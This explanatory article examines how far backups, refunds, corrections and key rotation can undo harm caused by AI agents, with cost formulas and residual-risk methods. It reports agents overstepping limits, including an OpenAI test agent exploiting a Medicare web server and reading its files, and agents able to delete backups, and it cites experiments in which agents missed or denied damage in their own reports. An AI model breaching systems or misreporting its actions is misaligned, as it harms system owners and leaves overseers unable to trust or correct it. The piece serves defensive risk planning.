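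A blockchain is a record of transfers shared by many computers. Once they have confirmed a transfer, no bank or administrator can cancel it. The sender has to persuade the recipient to send the tokens back, and after fifteen minutes this recipient no longer had them. The issuers of some dollar-backed coins can agree to freeze a holder's coins, but a freeze doesn't by itself return them. The agent's wallet luckily recovered to more than $300,000, mainly because publicity about the mistake generated trading fees.

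Card payments are easier to reverse. The merchant can issue a refund, which usually arrives within days. If the merchant refuses, the cardholder can dispute the charge with the bank, often within about 120 days. The bank can take the money back from the merchant if the evidence supports the claim. But disputes are meant for problems such as fraud, duplicate charges and goods that never arrive. If an owner gives an agent a card and the agent buys the wrong thing, the bank may decide that the owner authorised the purchase.

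Instant bank transfers, like blockchain payments, are hard to reverse. Payments through FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment system, are final once they settle, which takes seconds. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money but generally can't force the recipient to agree.

An owner can therefore limit the damage in advance by choosing how the agent pays. A card with a low spending limit gives some chance of a refund and caps the loss if there isn't one. For a blockchain wallet, the only reliable cap is the amount in it, which the owner has to keep checking because other people can add to it, as strangers did when they added far more than the $50,000 Pash had put in.

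### Messages

In late January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, was using the OpenClaw agent to send himself a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to Apple's iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) first reported the story, and The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reprinted it. The account is Boyd's own, and the article doesn't explain what the messages contained or why the agent sent them.

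Apple lets people retract an iMessage for two minutes after sending it. The recipient may read it before the sender retracts it, and devices with older software may keep it anyway. Nobody could retract 500 messages by hand in two minutes, so Boyd could do little more than stop the agent and explain to his contacts what had happened.

An explanation may be enough after meaningless spam, but it does less when people have acted on the message. After the false account-closure notices in the shop example, some customers may order elsewhere before the correction arrives. The correction also works only if customers read and believe it, and believing it is harder when it comes from the same address as the false notice.

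Gmail's "Undo Send" delays sending a message for up to 30 seconds so that the user can cancel it. Microsoft's recall feature tries to remove a message that has already arrived. It works only when the sender and the recipient belong to the same organisation, whose mail system controls both mailboxes, so it can't remove an email from a customer's mailbox at another provider. Even within a company, a colleague may have read or forwarded the message before the recall.

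A company can hold an agent's messages for longer than Gmail does. Suppose an agent writes ten messages a minute and the mail system holds each for ten minutes. If an alarm sounds when the queue reaches 20 messages, someone has eight minutes to empty it before the first one leaves. The system could also pause the queue automatically, without waiting for someone to react. The drawback is that urgent messages, such as login codes, would have to skip the queue. If the agent could skip it too, the delay would have the same gap as Railway's old 48-hour window, which covered the dashboard but not the API.

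### Disclosures

On 18 June 2026 (the morning of 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which seems to be a mistake. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, confirms the June date.

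OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found it could, without an account or password, make the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public page. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

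As far as OpenAI could tell, the agent hadn't deleted anything. Restoring the server from a backup would have removed the test file and nothing else important, and it would have left the vulnerability in place.

OpenAI described the vulnerability to the government, which closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. Publishing information removes the need to keep it secret, which is acceptable for spending statistics but not for patient records.

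The other remedy is for whoever obtained the information to delete it, but the owner has to trust that they have done so. Press reports don't say whether OpenAI has deleted what its agent retrieved. Immediate deletion might have been a mistake, because investigators needed the agent's logs to find out what it had done. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. If OpenAI backs up such logs, the disclosure becomes harder to contain, because each backup is another copy of the information to delete.

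A disclosure is also harder to notice than a deletion, because the owner still has all the data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't report it until 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Someone else could have used the same vulnerability during the almost twelve weeks between the breach and the email.

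At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon apologised and said the company now notifies those affected immediately, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A company that runs agents should probably do the same, since those affected may have no other way to find out.

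### Leaked passwords and keys

A leaked password or key is easier to deal with than leaked records because its owner can make it useless. Suppose a coding agent adds the shop's `settings.env`, the file of passwords that git was supposed to ignore, to a public repository at 10:00. An engineer who notices at 10:30 could rewrite the git history so that the file no longer appears, which is often people's first idea.

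But anyone who downloaded the repository in that half hour still has the file. The hosting company may also still show the old commit to people who know its identifier. Automated programs search public repositories for keys and can find new ones within minutes.

The engineer should instead create new keys, switch the shop's programs to them and revoke the old ones. If someone is already misusing a key, she should revoke it first and accept that the shop will stop working for a while. She can usually do this herself, using the dashboard of each service that issued a key. She can clean up the git history later.

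Revoking a key doesn't undo what someone did with it. In half an hour, someone can copy the customer table or create a second key that keeps working after she revokes the first. She has to check each service's log for unfamiliar requests, new keys and new accounts. If the log shows that someone copied the customer table, replacing the keys won't reverse that disclosure of personal data.

A key may need replacing even if an agent only read it. The agent's session log may contain the key, and if the model runs on another company's servers, the key was sent there too.

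Restoring a backup after a leak can undo the steps taken to contain it. If the shop stores its employees' passwords in its own database and resets the leaked ones at 11:00, restoring the 02:00 backup makes the leaked passwords valid again. The shop should keep a list of such resets outside the database and reapply them after any restore, as it would with requests to erase personal data.

### Compensating actions

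Refunds, corrections and new keys are compensating actions, which offset an earlier action without erasing it. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out how to organise such actions. A database normally carries out all of a transaction or none of it, and it may lock the records involved until the transaction ends. If that takes hours, other users may have to wait.

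Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each step has a compensating step, written in advance. If any step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for those already completed, starting with the most recent.

Working back doesn't return everything to its earlier state. In one of their examples, a system cancelling a flight reservation should subtract one from the current number of reservations. It can't restore the number from before the booking, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled since. Restoring an old customer table would make the same mistake by overwriting Ben's new address.

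Suppose an agent arranges a weekend trip to an island for a customer and five friends:

| Step | What the agent does | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves a cabin | Cancels the reservation | A $25 cancellation fee |
| 2 | Pays the $200 price by card | Gets a $200 refund | A few days without the money |
| 3 | Emails the five friends to confirm the trip | Emails a correction | Both emails, and anything the friends did in between |
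| 4 | Tries to book the ferry, which is full | None needed | Nothing |

The agent corrects the email, gets the refund and cancels the cabin, in that order. Every compensating action works, but the customer has still lost $25, and a friend who quickly bought a train ticket to the harbour may have lost the $60 it cost. Someone else who wanted the cabin may have seen it was taken and gone elsewhere. Other people can see the state of a saga between steps, and compensation can't change the decisions they made based on it.

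Restoring the cabin company's database to a point before step 1 would be worse than compensating, because the reservation would disappear while the card company still had a record of the payment. PocketOS had the same kind of mismatch after loading its old backup.

The agent could have avoided most of this by booking the ferry first and sending the emails last. Actions that are hard to compensate for should generally come at the end, when little else can fail. An agent that plans as it goes may not choose that order, so the software around it can hold outgoing messages until the other steps have succeeded.

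A compensating action can fail, for example if the bank rejects a refund because the customer has closed the card account. The system then needs a record that the customer is still owed money, so that someone can try again. To do that safely, they need to know whether the first attempt worked, and restoring a backup can erase the record of that.

### What a restored agent forgets

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, treats an agent's memories, its records of unfinished work and its external commitments as different kinds of state. A saved copy can restore the memories and the record of a half-finished booking, but the booking steps already taken may need compensating actions. It can't reverse external effects, because other people hold the money or the message.

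Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that researchers have concentrated more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how agents recover from errors. They call rollback "the rarest capability" in the lifecycle of an agent's stored state. They also argue that external commitments must remain traceable to the internal records that authorised them. Restoring an agent to an earlier state can break that connection by erasing its record of a payment that has already been made.

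Lobstar Wilde made its mistake after losing memory, though in a crash rather than a restore. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains that a tool name over the 200-character limit made the agent's conversation impossible to load, so he had to start a new one. The agent's personality and notes survived in files, but the fact that it already held 52 million tokens was only in the lost conversation. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.

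Pash told the agent to catch up by reading old conversations. From these it learned its habit of buying tokens for strangers, but not how many tokens it already held. It then bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only after buying, and treated the entire balance as the new purchase. Finance Magnates instead blamed a misplaced decimal point and reported that the agent should have sent 52,439 tokens. Pash's explanation is more convincing because the transfer emptied the agent's holdings, and a decimal error would have matched the exact balance only by coincidence.

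A restored agent can also repeat a payment that was correct the first time. Suppose the shop owes a customer $40 for order 1842:

| Time | Event | Shop's database | Payment provider's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The shop saves a restore point | Refund due | No refund |
| 14:10 | The agent refunds the customer | Refund paid | One refund |
| 15:00 | The agent damages the database | Unreadable | One refund |
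| 15:20 | An engineer restores the 14:00 state | Refund due | One refund |
| 15:25 | The agent resumes work | Refund paid | Two refunds, $80 in total |

The restore worked as designed, and the agent acted correctly on the data in the restored database, but the customer now has $40 too much and the shop has to ask for it back.

A stable request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, can prevent a duplicate refund. The shop sends each refund with an identifier such as `refund-1842-1`, meaning the first refund for order 1842. The provider stores the identifier with the result. When the same identifier arrives at 15:25, the provider returns the result from 14:10 without paying again. This works even after the shop restores its database, because the provider keeps the record.

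The identifier has to be the same after the restore. If the agent makes up a random one for each request, or writes its own description of the refund, the request it sends after the restore will look new. The shop's software should therefore build the identifier from the order instead of leaving it to the agent. The identifier also needs the number at the end, because a customer may return two items from one order on different days, and an identifier based only on the order would block the second refund.

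Even a stable identifier stops working once the provider has deleted it, which may happen after as little as 24 hours. If the shop restores a database from three days earlier, the provider may treat resubmitted refunds as new. The identifier also doesn't prevent a second payment if the agent switches to another method, such as a bank transfer, after the card refund seems to have failed. Many messaging services don't check for repeats. On a blockchain, submitting the same signed transaction twice normally pays only once, but an agent that signs a new transaction pays again.

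A restore can also cause the opposite error, in which a customer who is owed a refund doesn't get one. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence and the last order before 14:00 was 1900, the next customer after the restore gets number 1901, which another customer already had at 14:05. If the new order later needs a refund, its identifier may match one the provider has already received. The provider may then reject the request or return the old result, and the new customer gets no refund. Skipping a few thousand order numbers after a restore avoids this.

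Because identifiers can fail in many ways, an engineer should keep a restored agent disconnected from payment and messaging services while she updates its database. She can download the provider's list of payments since 14:00, which would include the $40 refund, and the mail system's list of sent messages, then mark those actions as done in the restored database. The agent should resume work only after that.

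### What can be restored or compensated

The table covers cases where a usable backup exists and the owner acts quickly. "Neither" means that no later action reliably offsets the harm, although some may reduce it.

| Harm | Restored, compensated or neither | Who has to cooperate | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered records | Restored | Whoever controls the backup | Writes after the recovery point, unless someone rebuilds them |
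| Mistaken card payment | Compensated by a refund or dispute | The merchant or the banks | Fees and days without the money |
| Mistaken instant or blockchain payment | Compensated if the recipient returns it; otherwise neither | The recipient | Up to the full amount |
| Message sent to the wrong people or with false content | Compensated by a correction | The recipients, who have to read and believe it | What they learned or did before the correction |
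| Leaked password or key | Compensated by replacing it | The service that issued it | Anything someone did with it first |
| Disclosed personal or secret information | Neither | Everyone who has a copy, if they are to delete it | What people remember, and copies that nobody knows about |

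## How much risk reduction a backup can be credited with

An accident costs money even when the backup works, and much more when it doesn't. A company can estimate the average cost per year with this formula:

expected yearly loss = f × [(1 − p) × C_restored + p × C_unrestored]

Here f is the number of damaging events a year, and p is the chance that the restore fails when needed. C_restored is the cost of an event when the restore succeeds, including downtime and lost writes, and C_unrestored is the cost when it fails. Layer of protection analysis uses similar inputs. AIChE lists them as the frequency of the cause, the failure probabilities of the layers and the severity of the consequence. The method normally has no term for C_restored, because it assumes that a working layer eliminates the consequence.

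Suppose an agent damages the online shop's database once every two years, so f is 0.5. An event costs $10,000 if the restore works and $500,000 if it fails. All the shop's figures in this section are invented. With p at 0.1, the average event costs 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $59,000, and half an event a year comes to $29,500. The last column adds $100,000 per event for external effects, such as messages and payments that no restore reverses:

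| Backup | p | Yearly loss | Yearly loss with external effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Fails 1 time in 10 | 0.1 | $29,500 | $79,500 |
| Fails 1 time in 100 | 0.01 | $7,450 | $57,450 |
| Fails 1 time in 100, but the agent can also delete it in 30% of events | 0.307 | $80,215 | $130,215 |

The external effects add $50,000 a year to every total, however good the backup is. When they are included, the backup that fails 1 time in 100 divides the loss by about 5 instead of about 34.

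The shop probably doesn't know f, but it can still compare backups. Because f multiplies everything else in the formula, a wrong value scales all the totals equally and doesn't change their order. The shop needs a realistic f only to decide whether a better backup is worth its price.

### Common causes in numbers

The last row of the table describes a common-cause failure. The agent can delete the backup in 30% of events, and the backup is counted as lost in all of them. In the other 70%, it is assumed to have a 1% chance of failing, so p is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307. The yearly loss is almost eleven times what it would be if the agent could never reach the backup.

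Making the restore more reliable hardly helps. Cutting its failure rate to 1 in 1,000 in cases where the agent can't reach the backup would save the shop about $1,500 a year, while removing the agent's ability to delete the backup would save almost $73,000.

An agent that can delete a backup won't always do so. If it deleted the backup in only a quarter of those events, the yearly loss would be about $25,600. But nobody has measured that fraction for the shop's agent, so the shop shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

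Even $80,215 may be too low, because events in which the agent has broad permissions probably do more damage too. Suppose a failed restore costs $1.2 million in the 30% of events where the agent can reach the backup and $200,000 in the others. The average is still $500,000, but the yearly loss rises to $184,165 because the backup is more likely to fail in the more expensive events.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation of customer-service agents. An attack made harmful actions more likely and recovery less likely, and it widened the effects of each action. Multiplying the averages of these factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the simulated average loss was $1,775, 2.1 times as much. The parameters were illustrative, so the exact ratio doesn't carry over to other systems.

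Shared causes also limit the value of a second backup. Two backups that each fail 1 time in 10 will both fail 1 time in 100 if their failures are independent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is safe to deploy, includes a standard bound for cases where nobody knows how the failures are related. Under that bound, the chance that both backups fail could be anything from 0 to 1 in 10. At 1 in 10, the shop's expected loss is still $29,500 a year, even with two backups.

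### What restore tests prove

If a restore fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, gives the exact bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Thirty tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.1, and 300 give about 0.01.

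The bound is cautious. After 30 clean tests, the real p may be far below 0.1, but the shop has no evidence of that yet. One failure in the 30 tests would raise the bound to about 0.15. If the shop then fixes the fault, it should start counting again, because the earlier tests were of a different setup.

An organization that tests restores every night, as DataTalks.Club does, needs about ten months to collect 300 results. Quarterly tests would take 75 years to produce 300 results and seven and a half years to produce 30. Combining results over such long periods is questionable because the database software, encryption key or restore script will have changed. Srivastava proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that people repeat only the tests affected by a change.

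Frequent tests also find broken backups sooner. Most backup faults cause no visible problem in normal operation, and AIChE calls such faults "unrevealed" or latent. Suppose a backup breaks on average once every two years and stays broken until a test finds it. It will be broken about a fifth of the time with yearly tests and about 2% of the time with monthly tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If the same administrator runs all 30, nobody will discover that the restore needs a password only she knows. The 30 successes are then almost no evidence that the shop could restore its data while she is on holiday.

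Scheduled tests leave out the accidents that matter most, because the tests run on ordinary nights, when no agent has just used its deletion rights and the newest backup probably contains good data. Three hundred clean tests can support the 0.01 in the shop's calculation, but they provide no evidence about the 30% of events in which the agent can delete the backup, or about how often corruption reaches every copy before anyone notices.

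The shop has to test deletion and corruption separately. For deletion, it can try to delete a dummy backup with every credential the agent could find, and a single success is enough to show that the protection doesn't work. For corruption, it can put wrong values into a few dummy customer accounts and see whether anyone notices before the last clean copy expires.

### The human part of p

A restore also works only if someone notices the damage, decides to restore and finishes before the last clean copy expires. Srivastava calculates the chance of a successful response by multiplying the chance of detecting a failure, the chance of acting in time after detection, and the chance that the action then works.

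Suppose the shop has a 90% chance of noticing the damage in time, a 95% chance of then deciding in time, and a 99% chance that the restore works. The chance of all three steps succeeding is about 85%, so p is about 0.15. The yearly loss is then about $42,600, compared with $7,450 when the calculation includes only the restore. Raising the reliability of the restore to 99.9% reduces the loss to about $40,700. Raising the chance of noticing to 98% instead reduces the loss to about $24,200.

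The shop shouldn't rely on the agent to report the damage. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments with small models, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials where it caused damage, mostly because it reached its step limit first. Agents missed or denied the change in at least 4% of the reports they wrote.

The decision to restore can be slow because a restore discards recent writes, and an engineer may prefer to spend a few hours trying to repair the live database. Agreeing beforehand on who can order a restore and how long to attempt a repair helps. If a backup is about to expire, the engineer should first extend its retention or copy it elsewhere so that it remains available while she investigates.

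Srivastava credits human oversight only if somebody has measured it by planting errors under a realistic workload and the person can block or reverse the action. Recovery drills take time, so a company will usually have few results. Even if ten out of ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 69%. The drills should also cover nights and weekends, because a team that responds within minutes on a Tuesday morning may not notice a Friday evening deletion until Monday.

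### Why published incidents cannot supply the numbers

Because f is a rate, it can't be calculated from reports of real accidents alone. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents. Of these, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. But nobody knows how many agents were working on how many databases, or for how long, so the 32 cases could have come from ten thousand databases or ten million.

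*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a larger catalogue, with 487 records, and has the same problem. The researchers warn against using it to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved actual harm. That share rose to 40% when they left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records, so it depends heavily on where they found their cases. They did not statistically analyse whether controls had worked, because the sources covered this too poorly.

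Many incidents never become public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. For computer security in general, *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public, and that these are skewed by revenue, industry and type of incident.

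Selective reporting can badly distort estimates of p, the probability that a restore fails. An engineer who restores a table in ten minutes rarely writes about it, so successes may be underreported. If 990 of 1,000 restores after accidental deletions worked and 10 failed, the true p would be 0.01. But if 1% of the successes and half of the failures reached the news, the public record would contain about 10 successes and 5 failures, and p would appear to be about 0.33. The bias can also go the other way, because a company that has permanently lost its customers' data has good reasons to keep quiet.

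The PocketOS case shows that a single API call can remove a database and its visible backups, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily present drug regulators with a similar problem. The reports are useful for discovering that a side effect exists, but according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of reports to decide how common it is.

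A company's own records are more relevant but usually too few. If damaging events happen independently at a steady rate, a year without one supports only an f below about 3, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. To support its figure of 0.5, the shop would need six years without an event, or one year without an event across six similar databases. Near misses, such as deletions that a permission blocked or that someone reversed during a soft-delete window, are more frequent, so they are worth recording.

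### Arguments for and against credit

The best argument for crediting a backup is that it can help with mistakes nobody predicted. A rule against a dangerous command has to name the command or detect its effect, but a clean copy is useful however the agent deleted the data. A company can also test a restore without involving the agent. If the company switches to a new model, the new agent may make more mistakes or find more credentials, but last night's backup will load as before.

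An experiment by Kaya and colleagues supports this. They wrote scripts for 22 kinds of database mistake and ran the applicable ones on four relational databases, without an AI model. Each vendor's minimum documented backup setup reversed every loss of protected rows, but it did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created on MySQL and MariaDB. They ran the restores immediately or ten minutes later, so they tested the backup tools but not whether a company would notice the damage before its backups expired.

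One argument against relying on expected yearly loss is that an average doesn't show how bad a single event can be. With p at 0.01, the shop can expect a $500,000 loss about once in 200 years. If the agent can delete the backup in 30% of events, that becomes about once every six and a half years. The expected yearly loss is then only $80,215, but a shop with $300,000 in the bank would not survive a single $500,000 loss. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate check on whether the organisation could withstand a severe but plausible event.

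Another objection is that some harm can't be reversed. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of review or reversibility can satisfy a strict limit on such harm, and only making the action impossible can. The proof assumes that nothing except prevention affects irreversible actions. This is too strong for human review, since a reviewer can sometimes stop a payment before it is sent. But it is correct for backups, which can't undo a disclosure, so a company should give them no credit against disclosures, however well the restores work.

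Backups may also encourage people to delegate more, though this is still untested. The formula shows how much extra delegation would cancel the benefit. Suppose the agent makes one damaging mistake per 100,000 commands and runs 50,000 commands a year, which gives the shop's f of 0.5. With p at 0.01 and no external effects, it could run about 34 times as many commands before the expected loss matched that of running the original 50,000 without a backup. In the worst row of the table, which includes external effects, 2.3 times as many commands would cancel the benefit.

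So the worry is most serious for a company whose agent can reach the backup or send messages and payments. Delegating more can still be worthwhile, because the value of the extra work, which the formula leaves out, may exceed the extra loss. But a company that gives an agent broader permissions because it has a backup should recalculate p, since those permissions may let the agent delete the backup.

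### FRIESA-K, a 2026 attempt to calculate residual risk

Several researchers have proposed formulas for the risk that remains after safeguards. *Belief at Risk* (2026) gives a simple one, which multiplies an agent's risk by one minus the effectiveness of its controls, so controls that are 80% effective leave a fifth of the risk. The shop could not give its backup a single percentage, because its more reliable backup removes 97% of the expected loss in the best case in the table and 57% in the worst.

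*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed formula, FRIESA-K. It multiplies the frequency of a threat by how reachable and exploitable the system is, how severe the final consequence would be and how far the damage could spread. It then divides the result by K, the effectiveness of the controls. K is the probability of a catastrophe within a set time without the controls, divided by the probability with them. Both probabilities come from a model in which the system moves between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic.

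If a catastrophe means a damaging event after which the restore fails, the shop's more reliable backup has a K of 100. When the agent can delete the backup in 30% of events, K falls to about 3.3, so K reflects the common cause well. But if the shop divides its $250,000 loss by 100, it gets $2,500 instead of $7,450. The $4,950 difference is the cost of events after which the restore works. FRIESA-K counts only the final consequence, so an analyst would have to calculate that cost separately and add it.

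Karim and colleagues apply the formula to a warehouse robot that must stop before a collision and to a bank's agent that processes loan documents. The controls reduce the probability of a catastrophe by about a third for the robot (K = 1.53) and a quarter for the bank agent (K = 1.34). The residual risk scores are 2,563,283 and 966,412, respectively. The researchers warn that these scores are not amounts of money and are useful only for comparison. Experts assigned the input values, and the formula multiplies factors as if they were independent, which can hide the kind of combined effect that Nagaraj and Lee found.

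The shop could not use such a score to decide whether a locked backup is worth its price, while the simpler formula at least gives an answer in dollars. Both worked examples also cover only 0.75 seconds, far too short for anyone to restore a database. Applied over several days, however, a model like theirs could help estimate p, because it can represent whether people notice the damage before the last clean copy expires.
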